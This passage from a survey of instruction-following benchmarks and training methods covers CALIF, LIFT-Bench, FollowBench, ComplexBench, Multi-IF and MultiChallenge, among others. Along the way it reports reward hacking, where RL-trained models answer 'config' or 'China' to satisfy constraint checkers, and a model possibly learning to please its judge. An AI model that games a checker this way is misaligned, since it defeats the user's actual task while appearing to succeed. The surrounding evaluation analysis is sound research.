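Some loss of quality is unavoidable. The judges ignore the constraints when they rate a response, so a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will look worse than an ordinary one, however skilful it is. But Yoon and colleagues' own training runs show that this is only part of the explanation. Even when responses met the constraints both before and after IF-RLVR training, their quality fell by an average of 1.26 points on a ten-point scale. In one case, the user asked for an explanation of a Python function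 in which no word appeared more than five times. The original model gave a reasonable explanation within the limit, while the trained model answered "config".

Their remedy, CALIF, adds a bonus for responses that would be plausible if the user had never mentioned the constraints. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

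The first term on the right concerns whether the response meets the constraints, which the programs check. The second term, which IF-RLVR leaves out, measures how likely the response is as a reply to the request alone. "Config" is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so the second term can penalize it.

Rewarding likely text directly doesn't work, because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-1.7B, the average response more than tripled in length and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore sets a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The average log-likelihoods of these two answers, both measured as replies to the request alone, give a lower bound $\ell_0$ and an upper bound $\ell_1$. In the usual case, where $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, a response with log-likelihood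 $\ell$ then earns

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{ver}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of constraints met. A response that fits the request less well than the original model's constrained answer gets no bonus. One that is more predictable than the unconstrained answer gets no reward at all.

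Across five model settings, IF-RLVR raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF had a quality score of 4.59 but raised the IFBench score to only 34.6%, less than half of IF-RLVR's gain. Developers who advertise IFBench scores therefore have a reason to prefer IF-RLVR.

CALIF's smaller gain carries over better to other tests. On three benchmarks that grade responses against rubrics, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR beat them in 14. Yoon and colleagues also tried a simpler safeguard, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. At the setting that fully restored Qwen3-1.7B's answer quality, the model scored 23.0% on IFBench, compared with 22.2% before training and 28.8% with CALIF.

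### LIFT-Bench: scoring the task along with the constraints

CALIF changes how a model trains, but the benchmark still doesn't score the main task. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, include the main task in the score. Their LIFT-Bench, from the company AI21 Labs, has 784 tasks that each ask for a document on a given topic. Most prompts include an outline, and each constraint applies to one section of it. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must trace the event's origins and discuss its importance to the sport. It must also be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times.

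Programs check the language and word counts. An LLM judge checks the content requirements and reads only the relevant section. If $\bar{s}$ is the share of outline requirements met and $\bar{b}$ is the share of all other constraints met, the score for a task with an outline is

$$0.1\,\bar{s} + 0.9\,\bar{b}$$

This is a partial-credit score, so it isn't comparable with IFBench's task-level pass rate.

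Goldstein and colleagues' formula penalizes a response that meets every formatting constraint without producing a meaningful document, but much less than they describe. They write that such a response scores close to zero. However, $\bar{b}$ gives a word count the same weight as a content requirement, so in a section with two formatting constraints and two content requirements, keyword stuffing in German could still earn half the credit.

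The judge is also lenient. Human annotators marked 78 of 305 sampled responses as failures, and the judge passed 45 of those when it was shown only the relevant section. It passed 68 when it read whole documents.

The best models do very well when constraints apply to single sections. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on these tasks and Kimi K3 0.95. LIFT-Bench also includes "flat" tasks, which have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole response, as IFEval and IFBench do. GPT-5.5 fell to 0.71 on these and Kimi K3 to 0.84, even though flat tasks carry far fewer constraints. Among tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one model still scored lower on the flat ones. Flat tasks may be harder partly because their constraints clash more often. The task-generation pipeline doesn't check different types of constraint against each other, and the ice hockey example asks for an English word in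 a German text.

The researchers also built a training set, LIFT-Train, with the same scoring method as the reward. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT-Train and another on IFTrain.

| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |

With IFTrain, the median response shrank from 114 words to 18 over 390 training steps. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received full reward. With LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 534 words.

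Scoring content thus appears to prevent the collapse, although the two training sets also differ in topic. But scoring content did not produce a general ability to follow instructions. Each training set mainly improved the benchmark that resembles it, and LIFT-Train added less than a point on IFBench and AdvancedIF.

### Inverse IFEval: instructions that go against trained habits

IFBench's constraints are unusual, but most don't directly oppose what developers teach a model to do. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions that reverse common habits in training data, such as commenting code and using bullet points. The benchmark has 1,012 items of eight types, half in Chinese and half in English. One item requires three sentences with one, two and three typing errors respectively. In another, the model must answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right.

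An LLM judge grades the responses. The researchers chose a judge and prompt separately for each type of instruction, which raised agreement with human experts from 88% to 98%. The table gives some of the English results, including those for two of the eight instruction types.

| Model | All types | Deliberately wrong answers | Correcting a faulty question |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.7% | 78.9% | 56.7% |
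| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 67.2% | 90.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 30.8% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4% | 0.0% | 17.8% |

Models generally did better when they could reason before answering. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which doesn't reason first, ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model override a habit. It could also help with the counting and planning that many of these items require, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

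The last column of the table arguably doesn't measure instruction following. In one of its items, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user asks how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response points out that none of the options is correct, though the prompt doesn't ask for this. Claude 4 Opus's low score in this column shows a weakness in spotting errors rather than in following instructions.

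Scores can also depend heavily on language. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking followed instructions to answer incorrectly 94.6% of the time in Chinese but only 58.4% in English, even though the items are translations of each other. A fixed habit of answering correctly should affect both versions, so at least part of the English failure must have another cause.

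## FollowBench, InFoBench and ComplexBench: single-turn requests graded point by point

IFEval and IFBench test only requirements that a short program can check. That excludes much of what people ask for, such as a respectful tone, a summary that captures the main points, or advice that suits a parent working from home. Three benchmarks released between October 2023 and July 2024 brought such requirements into single-turn tests. They grade each response on a series of narrow yes-or-no questions rather than on its overall quality, and GPT-4 answers most of these questions.

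### InFoBench: 2,250 questions about 500 requests

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 requests into 2,250 questions. The 252 easier requests come from an earlier dataset and average 2.74 questions each. Subject experts wrote the 248 harder ones, which average 6.29. A second expert had to agree that each request sounded natural and that each question was clear and tested only one thing.

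One of the harder requests is for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, followed by a two-sentence summary. It has eight questions:

1. Are there hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number?
6. Does a summary follow?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and key points?

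A near miss counts as a "no", so a single two-sentence review fails question 3. The benchmark's score, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), is a constraint-level pass rate:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response to request $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $m_i$ is the number of criteria for that request. Suppose a model's only mistake on the hotel reviews is one overlong review, so it meets 7 of 8 criteria. It also meets all 3 criteria on an easier request for a questionnaire to help guests write reviews. Its DRFR over the two requests is 10/11, or 91%, while its task-level pass rate is 50%.

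The score also depends on how the experts split the request. A model that writes ten perfect reviews but forgets the summary fails questions 6, 7 and 8 and gets 5 out of 8, or 63%. If the experts had written a single question about the summary, the same response would get 5 out of 6, or 83%. *TOWER* (2024) arranges InFoBench's questions in a weighted tree so that they don't all count equally, but a person or model still has to choose the tree.

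Splitting requests into yes-or-no questions makes human graders more consistent. Three experts compared pairs of responses to 50 requests, first with a general rating from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. Their agreement on which response was better rose from 0.28 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority answer to the questions 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. Grading with GPT-4 cost $19.40, while the experts' time cost an estimated $1,416.

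### FollowBench: one more constraint per level

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a plain request and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. For example, a request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1, then five Chinese films released before 1990 at level 2. The benchmark's 820 prompts form 164 of these sequences. Most use a single type of constraint, but some mix types.

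| Type | Level 1 | Level 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Chinese films | Released before 1990 |
| Situation | The user has worked remotely since the pandemic | The user has a small child at home |
| Style | Write like Shakespeare | Include a touch of humour |
| Format | Use a table with two named columns | Keep each explanation to 20 words |
| Example | Follow the pattern of the worked examples | One example follows a different pattern |

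FollowBench keeps the underlying request the same as it adds constraints, so a drop in score between two levels reflects the added constraint rather than a harder topic. In most benchmarks, prompts with five constraints are about different things from prompts with one. But FollowBench's design can't separate the number of constraints from their difficulty. The researchers chose challenging additions for some tasks, and the constraints for each request are added in a fixed order, so a failure at level 5 might mean that five constraints are too many or that the fifth is hard by itself.

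FollowBench reports task-level and constraint-level pass rates for each level. A third metric, Consistent Satisfaction Levels (CSL), counts how many levels in a row a model passes from level 1 and averages this over the ladders:

$$\text{CSL} = \frac{1}{g} \sum_{i=1}^{g} \sum_{k=1}^{5} S_{i,1} S_{i,2} \cdots S_{i,k}$$

where $g$ is the number of ladders and $S_{i,n}$ is 1 if the model meets every constraint at level $n$ of ladder $i$ and 0 if not. Each level adds 1 to the ladder's count only if the model passed that level and all the levels before it. A model that passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 therefore gets a 2 for that ladder, and a model that fails only level 1 gets a 0.

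GPT-4 had the highest CSL, at 3.3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that even the best models can follow only about three added constraints, but GPT-4 met all five on 61.9% of level 5 prompts. CSL is low partly because the count stops at the first failed level. After failing a level, GPT-4 also failed the later ones in only 42.2% of cases, compared with 64.0% for the much smaller ChatGLM3-6B.

FollowBench's verdicts within a prompt are also far from independent. At level 5, GPT-4 met 72.3% of individual constraints, so failed responses missed about 3.6 of their five constraints on average. Many of the prompts are closed tasks, such as extracting a fact from a text, where one wrong answer probably fails several constraints at once.

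Programs check the closed tasks, and GPT-4 grades the open-ended ones. GPT-4 is given the whole ladder of prompts so that it can identify what each level added. In a sample of 100 cases, its verdicts agreed with the majority of three human experts 88% of the time, compared with 79% when it was given only the final prompt. The experts agreed with one another 85% of the time.

### ComplexBench: steps and conditions

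Constraints in InFoBench and FollowBench mostly apply all at once. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, sampled requests from a large chat service and found that business and research users also write prompts with conditions, sometimes nested. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 prompts and 5,306 yes-or-no questions. It joins constraints in three ways: "And" (all at once), "Chain" (one task after another) and "Selection" (depending on a condition).

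One Selection prompt asks for a description of the Mona Lisa, in English if the painting contains an animal and otherwise in Chinese. Suppose it also required the Chinese version to be three sentences long and to mention Leonardo. A model that mistakenly detects an animal might write three English sentences that mention Leonardo. If a judge checked each criterion separately, the response would fail on the choice of branch but pass the other two, and score 2 out of 3. But those two requirements applied only to the Chinese version, so the response met them by coincidence.

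ComplexBench therefore changes a "yes" to a "no" if it depends on a failed criterion:

$$r'_q = r_q \prod_{p \in \text{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

where $r_q$ is the original verdict on question $q$ and $\text{Dep}(q)$ is the set of questions it depends on. The Mona Lisa response now scores 0 out of 3. With this rule, the benchmark agreed with human graders on which of two responses was better, or whether they tied, 61.4% of the time, up from 57.4% without it.

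The rule makes less sense for chains, where every question about a later task depends on the task before it. Another prompt asks what year the Mona Lisa was created, then for the background, then for its impact. A model that gets the year wrong could lose credit for an excellent account of the background.

The rule also lowers chain scores even if chains are no harder. GPT-4 met 88.1% of criteria on And prompts but only 76.6% on chains, and Wen and colleagues attribute such drops to the more complex structure. Suppose a chain has two tasks with three criteria each, close to the benchmark's average of 5.8 criteria per chain, and GPT-4 meets each criterion independently 88.1% of the time. It would score 88.1% on the first task. On the second, a criterion would count only if the model met it and all three from the first task, which would happen 60.2% of the time. The average is 74%, slightly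 below GPT-4's actual score, so the rule alone could account for the drop.

A separate test gives better evidence of how well models handle conditions. The researchers grouped prompts that differ only in the input, such as the Mona Lisa and a painting of a galloping horse, so that each requires a different branch. A model therefore can't pass by always choosing the same branch. The scoring is strict, because one missed criterion in any version fails the whole group. GPT-4 got every version completely right in only 14.9% of groups with nested conditions.

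### Early scores and later ones

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives results for the November 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which all three research teams tested.

| Model | FollowBench, all constraints met | FollowBench, CSL | InFoBench, criteria met | ComplexBench, criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.4% | 3.3 | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.2% | 2.9 | 86.7% | 68.2% |
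| Llama 2 70B Chat | 47.5% | 2.1 | 84.4% | Not tested |

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models on all three benchmarks. It uses DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and reports only task-level pass rates.

| Model | FollowBench | InFoBench | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.0% | 60.6% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.5% | 58.4% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 57.4% | 64.4% |

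The newer scores for InFoBench and ComplexBench give no partial credit, so their lower figures don't mean that models got worse. With InFoBench's mix of short and long requests, a model that met each criterion independently about 89% of the time, almost exactly GPT-4's rate in 2023, would complete roughly 60% of requests. Either GPT-4.1 was no better at these requests, or the change of judge and the more debatable criteria hide its progress.

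### WildIFEval: requests from real users

Researchers or annotators wrote most of the prompts in these benchmarks. Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) instead built *WildIFEval* from 7,523 requests that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. They took the first message of each conversation and removed code, toxic language and anything not in English. Llama 3.1 405B then estimated how likely each message was to be a writing task with constraints, and they kept the top 10%. GPT-4o split each request into its constraints, 3.25 on average.

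The most common constraints concern content, such as what to include or emphasize. Across the 14 models tested, length was the hardest type and emphasis was among the easiest. Programs can check length, which suggests that program-checked benchmarks cover more than the easy part of instruction following. The two strongest models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, still missed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of requests.

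As the number of constraints grew, models completed fewer requests but met about the same share of individual constraints. In FollowBench, by contrast, GPT-4's share fell from 84.7% at level 1 to 72.3% at level 5. One possible reason is that users' constraints usually fit together, while constraints that researchers add one by one may conflict. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) give some support for this in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*. They tested up to ten instructions per prompt and found that conflict between instructions was an important reason performance fell as they added more.

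WildIFEval is less representative than its source because the filtering removed coding requests and kept only the messages Llama was most confident about. Some of the prompts with many constraints are attempts to trick a model into producing forbidden content, so a model that properly refuses could lose points.

Using real requests also changed the ranking of models less than one might expect. Lior and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.82 with existing benchmarks, including IFEval and two tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the largest would rank near the top and the smallest near the bottom on almost any reasonable test. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that IFEval can be used to choose between two strong models for real users.

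### From ten constraints to 500

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), by Mehta and colleagues, has far more detailed rubrics. Its public benchmark, ComplexConstraints, has 75 prompts with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria each, 1,559 in total. A model that met each criterion independently 95% of the time would meet all the criteria for a prompt with an average number of them only about a third of the time. With only 75 prompts, a score near one third for fully completed prompts would have a standard error of about five percentage points, too large to separate closely matched models.

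One of its design rules is that experts should split a request as finely as is workable. This helps to locate mistakes, but it can also penalize one omission several times, as with the missing hotel summary. Another rule is that criteria should reflect what the user meant rather than the literal wording, which would avoid failures like the bold postscript in IFEval. Mehta and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 further prompts with rubric-based rewards, and report gains on other teams' benchmarks.

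IFScale, by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), sets many more constraints, but all of one simple kind. It gives a model 10 to 500 keywords to include in a response. The researchers tested 20 models from seven providers. According to *Prompt Design at Scale*, the strongest models' performance stayed stable at first and then fell more sharply beyond a certain number of keywords, a pattern the researchers call threshold decay.

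Keywords suit this experiment because each is easy alone. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, but wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time. A fall in IFScale scores therefore probably reflects the number of rules rather than their difficulty. Task-level scores are of little use at 500 keywords, because a model that included each word 98% of the time, independently, would miss only ten words on average but write a perfect response about once in 24,000 attempts.

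IFScale avoids the problems of an LLM judge because a program can find the keywords exactly, but few people would ever make such a request. It may also understate the difficulty weaker models have with semantic instructions. Goldstein and colleagues found that the LIFT-Bench scores of GPT-5 nano, a small model, fell more steeply as LLM-judged constraints were added than as program-checked ones were.

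They also kept the number of constraints on one section fixed while adding more elsewhere in the document. With each increase, the score on the unchanged section fell by an average of 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3. For the best recent models, then, a long list of instructions lowers scores only slightly if each instruction applies to its own part of the text.

### Different judges, different scores

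Grading semantic instructions makes these tests more realistic, but their scores are harder to reproduce than IFEval's. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met all constraints on 61.5% of FollowBench prompts. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report 50.9% for the same model in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. This 10.6-point gap is larger than the 7.5 points between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the earlier table. FollowBench scores from different papers therefore can't be compared safely unless the judge and test settings match.

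Zhou and Shbita found that ComplexBench scores for identical responses moved by up to 2% even when the same judge graded them again, and that switching between the Chinese and English prompts changed scores by 2% to 4%. Programs can remove some of this noise. A program could settle 17% of the questions in a ComplexBench sample. On those questions, GPT-4 alone agreed with humans 82% of the time. Agreement rose to 95% when GPT-4 only picked out the relevant passage and a program checked it.

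A judge may also favour its own writing. In FollowBench and ComplexBench, the version of GPT-4 that judged the responses in each benchmark also ranked first, as did DeepSeek-V3, the judge in WildIFEval. These were strong models, so their rankings alone don't prove bias. To check for bias in WildIFEval, Lior and colleagues had GPT-4o and two other models grade a sample of 500 tasks, and all three also ranked DeepSeek-V3 first.

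The risk is greater if developers train a model on verdicts from the same judge that later tests it. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 for both purposes. Their method raised Qwen3-4B's InFoBench score from 56.8% to 60.8%, just above GPT-4.1's. The model may have become better at following instructions, or better at getting high grades from DeepSeek-V3.1. Testing it with a second judge would help distinguish the two.

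Automatic splitting adds another source of error, because a judge can't penalize a model for breaking a constraint that the splitting model left out. *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark that also uses GPT-4o to write its criteria, had two annotators check the criteria for 10% of its prompts. Among other things, the annotators checked whether each criterion was explicit in the original request.

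## Multi-IF and MultiChallenge: instructions carried over a short conversation

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, an early multi-turn test. It has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 marks each reply out of ten. One question asks for a blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. GPT-4 itself averaged 8.99 in 2023, and Ye and colleagues note that leading models now score above 9, so the test is saturated.

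Two later benchmarks use pass-or-fail checks instead of ratings. Multi-IF adds constraints checked by a program as the conversation goes on, while MultiChallenge tests whether the last reply accounts for something said earlier.

### Multi-IF: one more constraint in each turn

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval from one turn to three and from English alone to eight languages. The first user message is an IFEval prompt. For each of the next two messages, the researchers picked one of IFEval's constraint types at random and had Llama 3.1 405B write it as a follow-up request. Llama and then human reviewers removed conversations with conflicting constraints, such as a short summary that must also have at least 800 words. Llama also translated the conversations, and annotators rewrote about 15% of the translations. The benchmark has 4,501 conversations, a fifth of them in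 English.

One conversation starts with a request for a funny advertisement for a divorce lawyer, at least 150 words long and with at least three highlighted passages. The user then requires an exact closing phrase in turn 2 and the keywords "support", "affordable" and "legal" in turn 3. Earlier constraints still apply, so a turn 3 advertisement that contains the keywords but omits the closing phrase fails. The user doesn't say this in the follow-up messages, though most people would assume it when a user is revising one text.

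The tested model writes all three replies itself. After each turn, programs check the new reply against every constraint so far. The score for turn $t$ is an average of four figures:

$$A_t = \frac{I_t^{\text{strict}} + C_t^{\text{strict}} + I_t^{\text{loose}} + C_t^{\text{loose}}}{4}$$

where $I_t$ is the share of individual constraints met and $C_t$ is the share of conversations in which the model met all of them. Half of the score therefore gives partial credit. All 14 models tested in 2024 scored lower with each turn. The table shows six of them, averaged over the eight languages.

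| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 87.7% | 78.3% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.4% | 78.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.7% | 70.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 72.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.7% | 71.5% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.8% | 62.4% | 54.0% |

### Why the scores fall

Multi-IF scores would fall even if models handled each constraint equally well in every turn, because the average number of constraints grows from about 1.5 in turn 1 to 3.5 by turn 3. A model that met each constraint independently 90% of the time would score about 88% in turn 1 and about 80% in turn 3. o1-preview's turn 1 score is almost exactly the same, but it falls 17 points by turn 3, so the growing number of constraints can account for roughly half of its fall.

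The other half could come from the longer conversation or from constraints that interfere with each other. Harada and colleagues found that each instruction becomes harder to follow alongside others in a single message, and they saw a similar decline when they added instructions turn by turn. Multi-IF has no version that puts all the constraints in one message, so its results can't separate the two causes.

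He and colleagues also calculated an instruction forgetting ratio, the share of constraints that a model met in one reply but broke in a later one. The two Gemini 1.5 models had the highest ratios. Forgetting may not be the cause, however. A model might remember a word limit but exceed it while fitting in three new keywords. The ratio was also generally higher between turns 1 and 2 than between turns 2 and 3, which one would not expect if models gradually lost track of old instructions.

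A companion measure, the error correction ratio, is the share of missed constraints that the model met in a later turn. o1-preview and o1-mini had the highest ratios, about 25%, which He and colleagues attribute to the models' hidden reasoning. Even 25% is low, because if the misses were random, a model that usually meets 90% of constraints would fix most of them on its next attempt. Most misses therefore seem to involve constraints that are hard for the model to meet in that particular text, or errors that it copies from its previous draft.

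The language results are harder to interpret. In turn 1, o1-preview scored higher in six of the other seven languages than in English, perhaps because the translated sets leave out constraints that don't suit the language, such as writing in capitals in Chinese. By turn 3, it scored highest in English. Its score fell most in Russian, from 83.5% to 53.1%, compared with a fall from 85.6% to 77.3% in English. He and colleagues suggest that models had too little Russian training data, but that doesn't explain why o1-preview did almost as well in Russian as in English in turn 1. Errors in Russian were especially common on constraints about how a response starts and ends, so those constraints or their checks may be part of the problem.

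### Newer Multi-IF scores

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported Multi-IF scores of 79.5% for o3-mini, 70.8% for GPT-4.1 and 60.9% for GPT-4o. LLM Stats' *Multi-IF*, a table of scores reported by developers, was last updated in June 2026. Its highest score is 80.6%, for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, and it includes no models from Anthropic or Google.

Developers summarize the three turns differently, so it's unclear how much progress these scores represent. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, averages strict accuracy over all three turns and uses only the Portuguese conversations. OpenAI doesn't explain which summary it used, but its 60.9% for GPT-4o is close to the 63.1% that He and colleagues found for turn 3 and far below their three-turn average of 73.3%. Qwen's 80.6% is ten points above the best model of 2024 if it is a turn 3 score,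 but less than two points above o1-preview's 78.9% if it is an average over all turns.

### MultiChallenge: four ways to lose track

The user in Multi-IF's example keeps revising one text, so a model can often satisfy an old constraint by copying a draft that already meets it. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, tests models on conversations that move on to new requests. Its 273 conversations have a fixed history and up to ten turns, five on average, and fall into four categories.

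| Category | Items | Earlier in the conversation | Last user message | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | The user is planning a children's film festival and rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18 | Suggest historical films about diverse cultures | Recommends a film rated 15 |
| Inference memory | 113 | The user wants an Italian restaurant and mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy | Give me dessert recipes to make for her | Includes a recipe with nuts |
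| Versioned editing | 41 | The user changes a schedule several times | Go back to the plan from before the workshop's ending time changed, and edit that | Edits the wrong version |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The assistant explains that the user must register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi | It's connected, so all that's left is to choose a book, right? | Agrees |

Only instruction retention tests instruction following in the narrow sense. In these items, the user's first message states a rule that explicitly covers the whole conversation, and the user never contradicts it. The nut allergy is a fact rather than an instruction, and the model has to work out that it matters for dessert. Versioned editing involves an instruction, but much of the difficulty is in finding the right version and copying it accurately. In the e-reader conversation, a good reply corrects the user.

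MultiChallenge's overall score is the plain average of the four category scores, so instruction retention determines only a quarter of it. A model could improve by several points overall without getting better at retaining instructions.

MultiChallenge used one language model to plan each conversation's scenario and another to play a user trying to make the assistant fail. A model picked at random from six leading ones played the assistant. People then edited the conversations, changing about a quarter of the text on average. This took 74 minutes per item, compared with 154 minutes to write one from scratch. Because the assistant's earlier replies are already written, the self-coherence category usually tests whether a model stays consistent with replies that came from a different model.

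### One yes-or-no question per item

For each MultiChallenge item, a person writes a yes-or-no question that the judge can answer from the final reply alone, without reading the rest of the conversation. In the nut allergy example, the question is whether any of the suggested dessert recipes contains nuts. The question's writer has already worked out that the allergy matters, so the judge only has to check ingredients. The paper defines "yes" as a pass, but here the passing answer is clearly "no", so the scoring has to account for each question's wording.

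With these questions, the judge agreed with human raters about 93% of the time, compared with 36% for a judge that read the whole conversation and a general description of the category. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues point out that the judges were themselves bad at this kind of conversation. Such a judge may therefore overlook the allergy when it grades a recipe.

The 93% agreement is less impressive given that most responses failed. Human raters passed only about 23% of the responses from the six models, so a judge that failed every response without reading it would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The judge did considerably better than that baseline with the questions and much worse without them, which suggests that without them it passed many bad responses.

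Asking only one question can miss other faults in a reply. For example, a reply that refuses to give any recipes contains no nuts, so it could pass. The method also limits what the benchmark can test, because Scale AI leaves out items whose question is too hard for current judges to answer. Audio MultiChallenge, Scale AI's version for spoken dialogue, uses several criteria for each conversation, and AdvancedIF does the same for typed conversations.

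### Disagreement over the judge

The original judge was GPT-4o. In a footnote to its GPT-4.1 announcement, OpenAI said that this grader "frequently mis-scores model responses" and that o3-mini, a reasoning model, was much more accurate on the samples OpenAI had inspected. OpenAI published scores from both graders.

| Model | GPT-4o as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44.9% | 52.9% |
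| GPT-4.5 | 43.8% | 50.1% |
| o3-mini | 39.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0% | 31.1% |

Changing the judge raised the scores of all eight models in OpenAI's comparison by 5 to 16 points. The new judge, o3-mini, doesn't seem to have favoured its own responses, which gained 10 points, close to the average of 9. But the change reduced GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o from 10.5 points to 6.3. OpenAI advertised the larger lead, which came from the judge it considered unreliable.

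Scale AI replaced GPT-4o as the judge in February 2026, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than o3-mini. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) report that agreement with human raters rose by more than five percentage points, but they don't give the level before or after. A rise of that size from the original 93% would bring agreement close to 100%, so GPT-4o had probably become less accurate on newer models' responses. Scale AI also revised 54 items, a fifth of the benchmark, to tighten the questions and remove cases in which several replies could reasonably pass.

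Results from the new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, don't clearly support the higher scores that o3-mini gave as a judge. Scale Labs' current *MultiChallenge* leaderboard lists GPT-4.1 at 39.4%, close to the 38.3% it received with GPT-4o as the judge. If Scale AI regraded GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini may have been too generous, but the leaderboard doesn't specify which older models were regraded.

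### Keeping only the items that models failed

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it. The six models, which also played the assistant, were o1-preview, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B. Human reviewers also checked that the failures were fair.

This rule lowers absolute scores by design. Since at least three of the six models failed each item, the six couldn't average more than 50% on those responses. They actually averaged about 23%, so four or five of them failed a typical item. Because the researchers searched for conversations that cause failures and discarded the rest, a score of 40% doesn't mean that a model mishandles 60% of ordinary conversations.

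The rule also puts those six models at a disadvantage against all others, as the paper acknowledges. With automatic grading, Llama 3.2 3B scored 16.9%, slightly more than the 16.5% of Llama 3.1 405B, which is 135 times larger. The smaller model probably wasn't better at conversation. The researchers chose the items partly because the larger model failed them, and they didn't use the smaller model in the selection. Llama 3.3 70B also beat the 405B model, with 23.2%.

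Comparisons are safer when a handicapped model wins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview outscored every open model in the paper despite their handicap, so their lead was real and may have been larger than the scores show. The six handicapped models can also be compared with one another, because the same rule applied to all of them. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues expect comparisons between later models to be fair too. That is mostly reasonable, but a new Claude or Gemini could inherit some of its predecessor's weaknesses, which the items target.

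Selection may also explain why scores showed no visible trend as conversations got longer. The researchers conclude that reasoning rather than length makes the benchmark hard, but they had removed the easy items at every length. If short conversations are usually easier, the ones that remained would be unusually hard for their length, which could hide a trend. The conversations also had at most ten turns, too few to rule out the decline that SEQUOR and EvolIF measure over dozens of turns.

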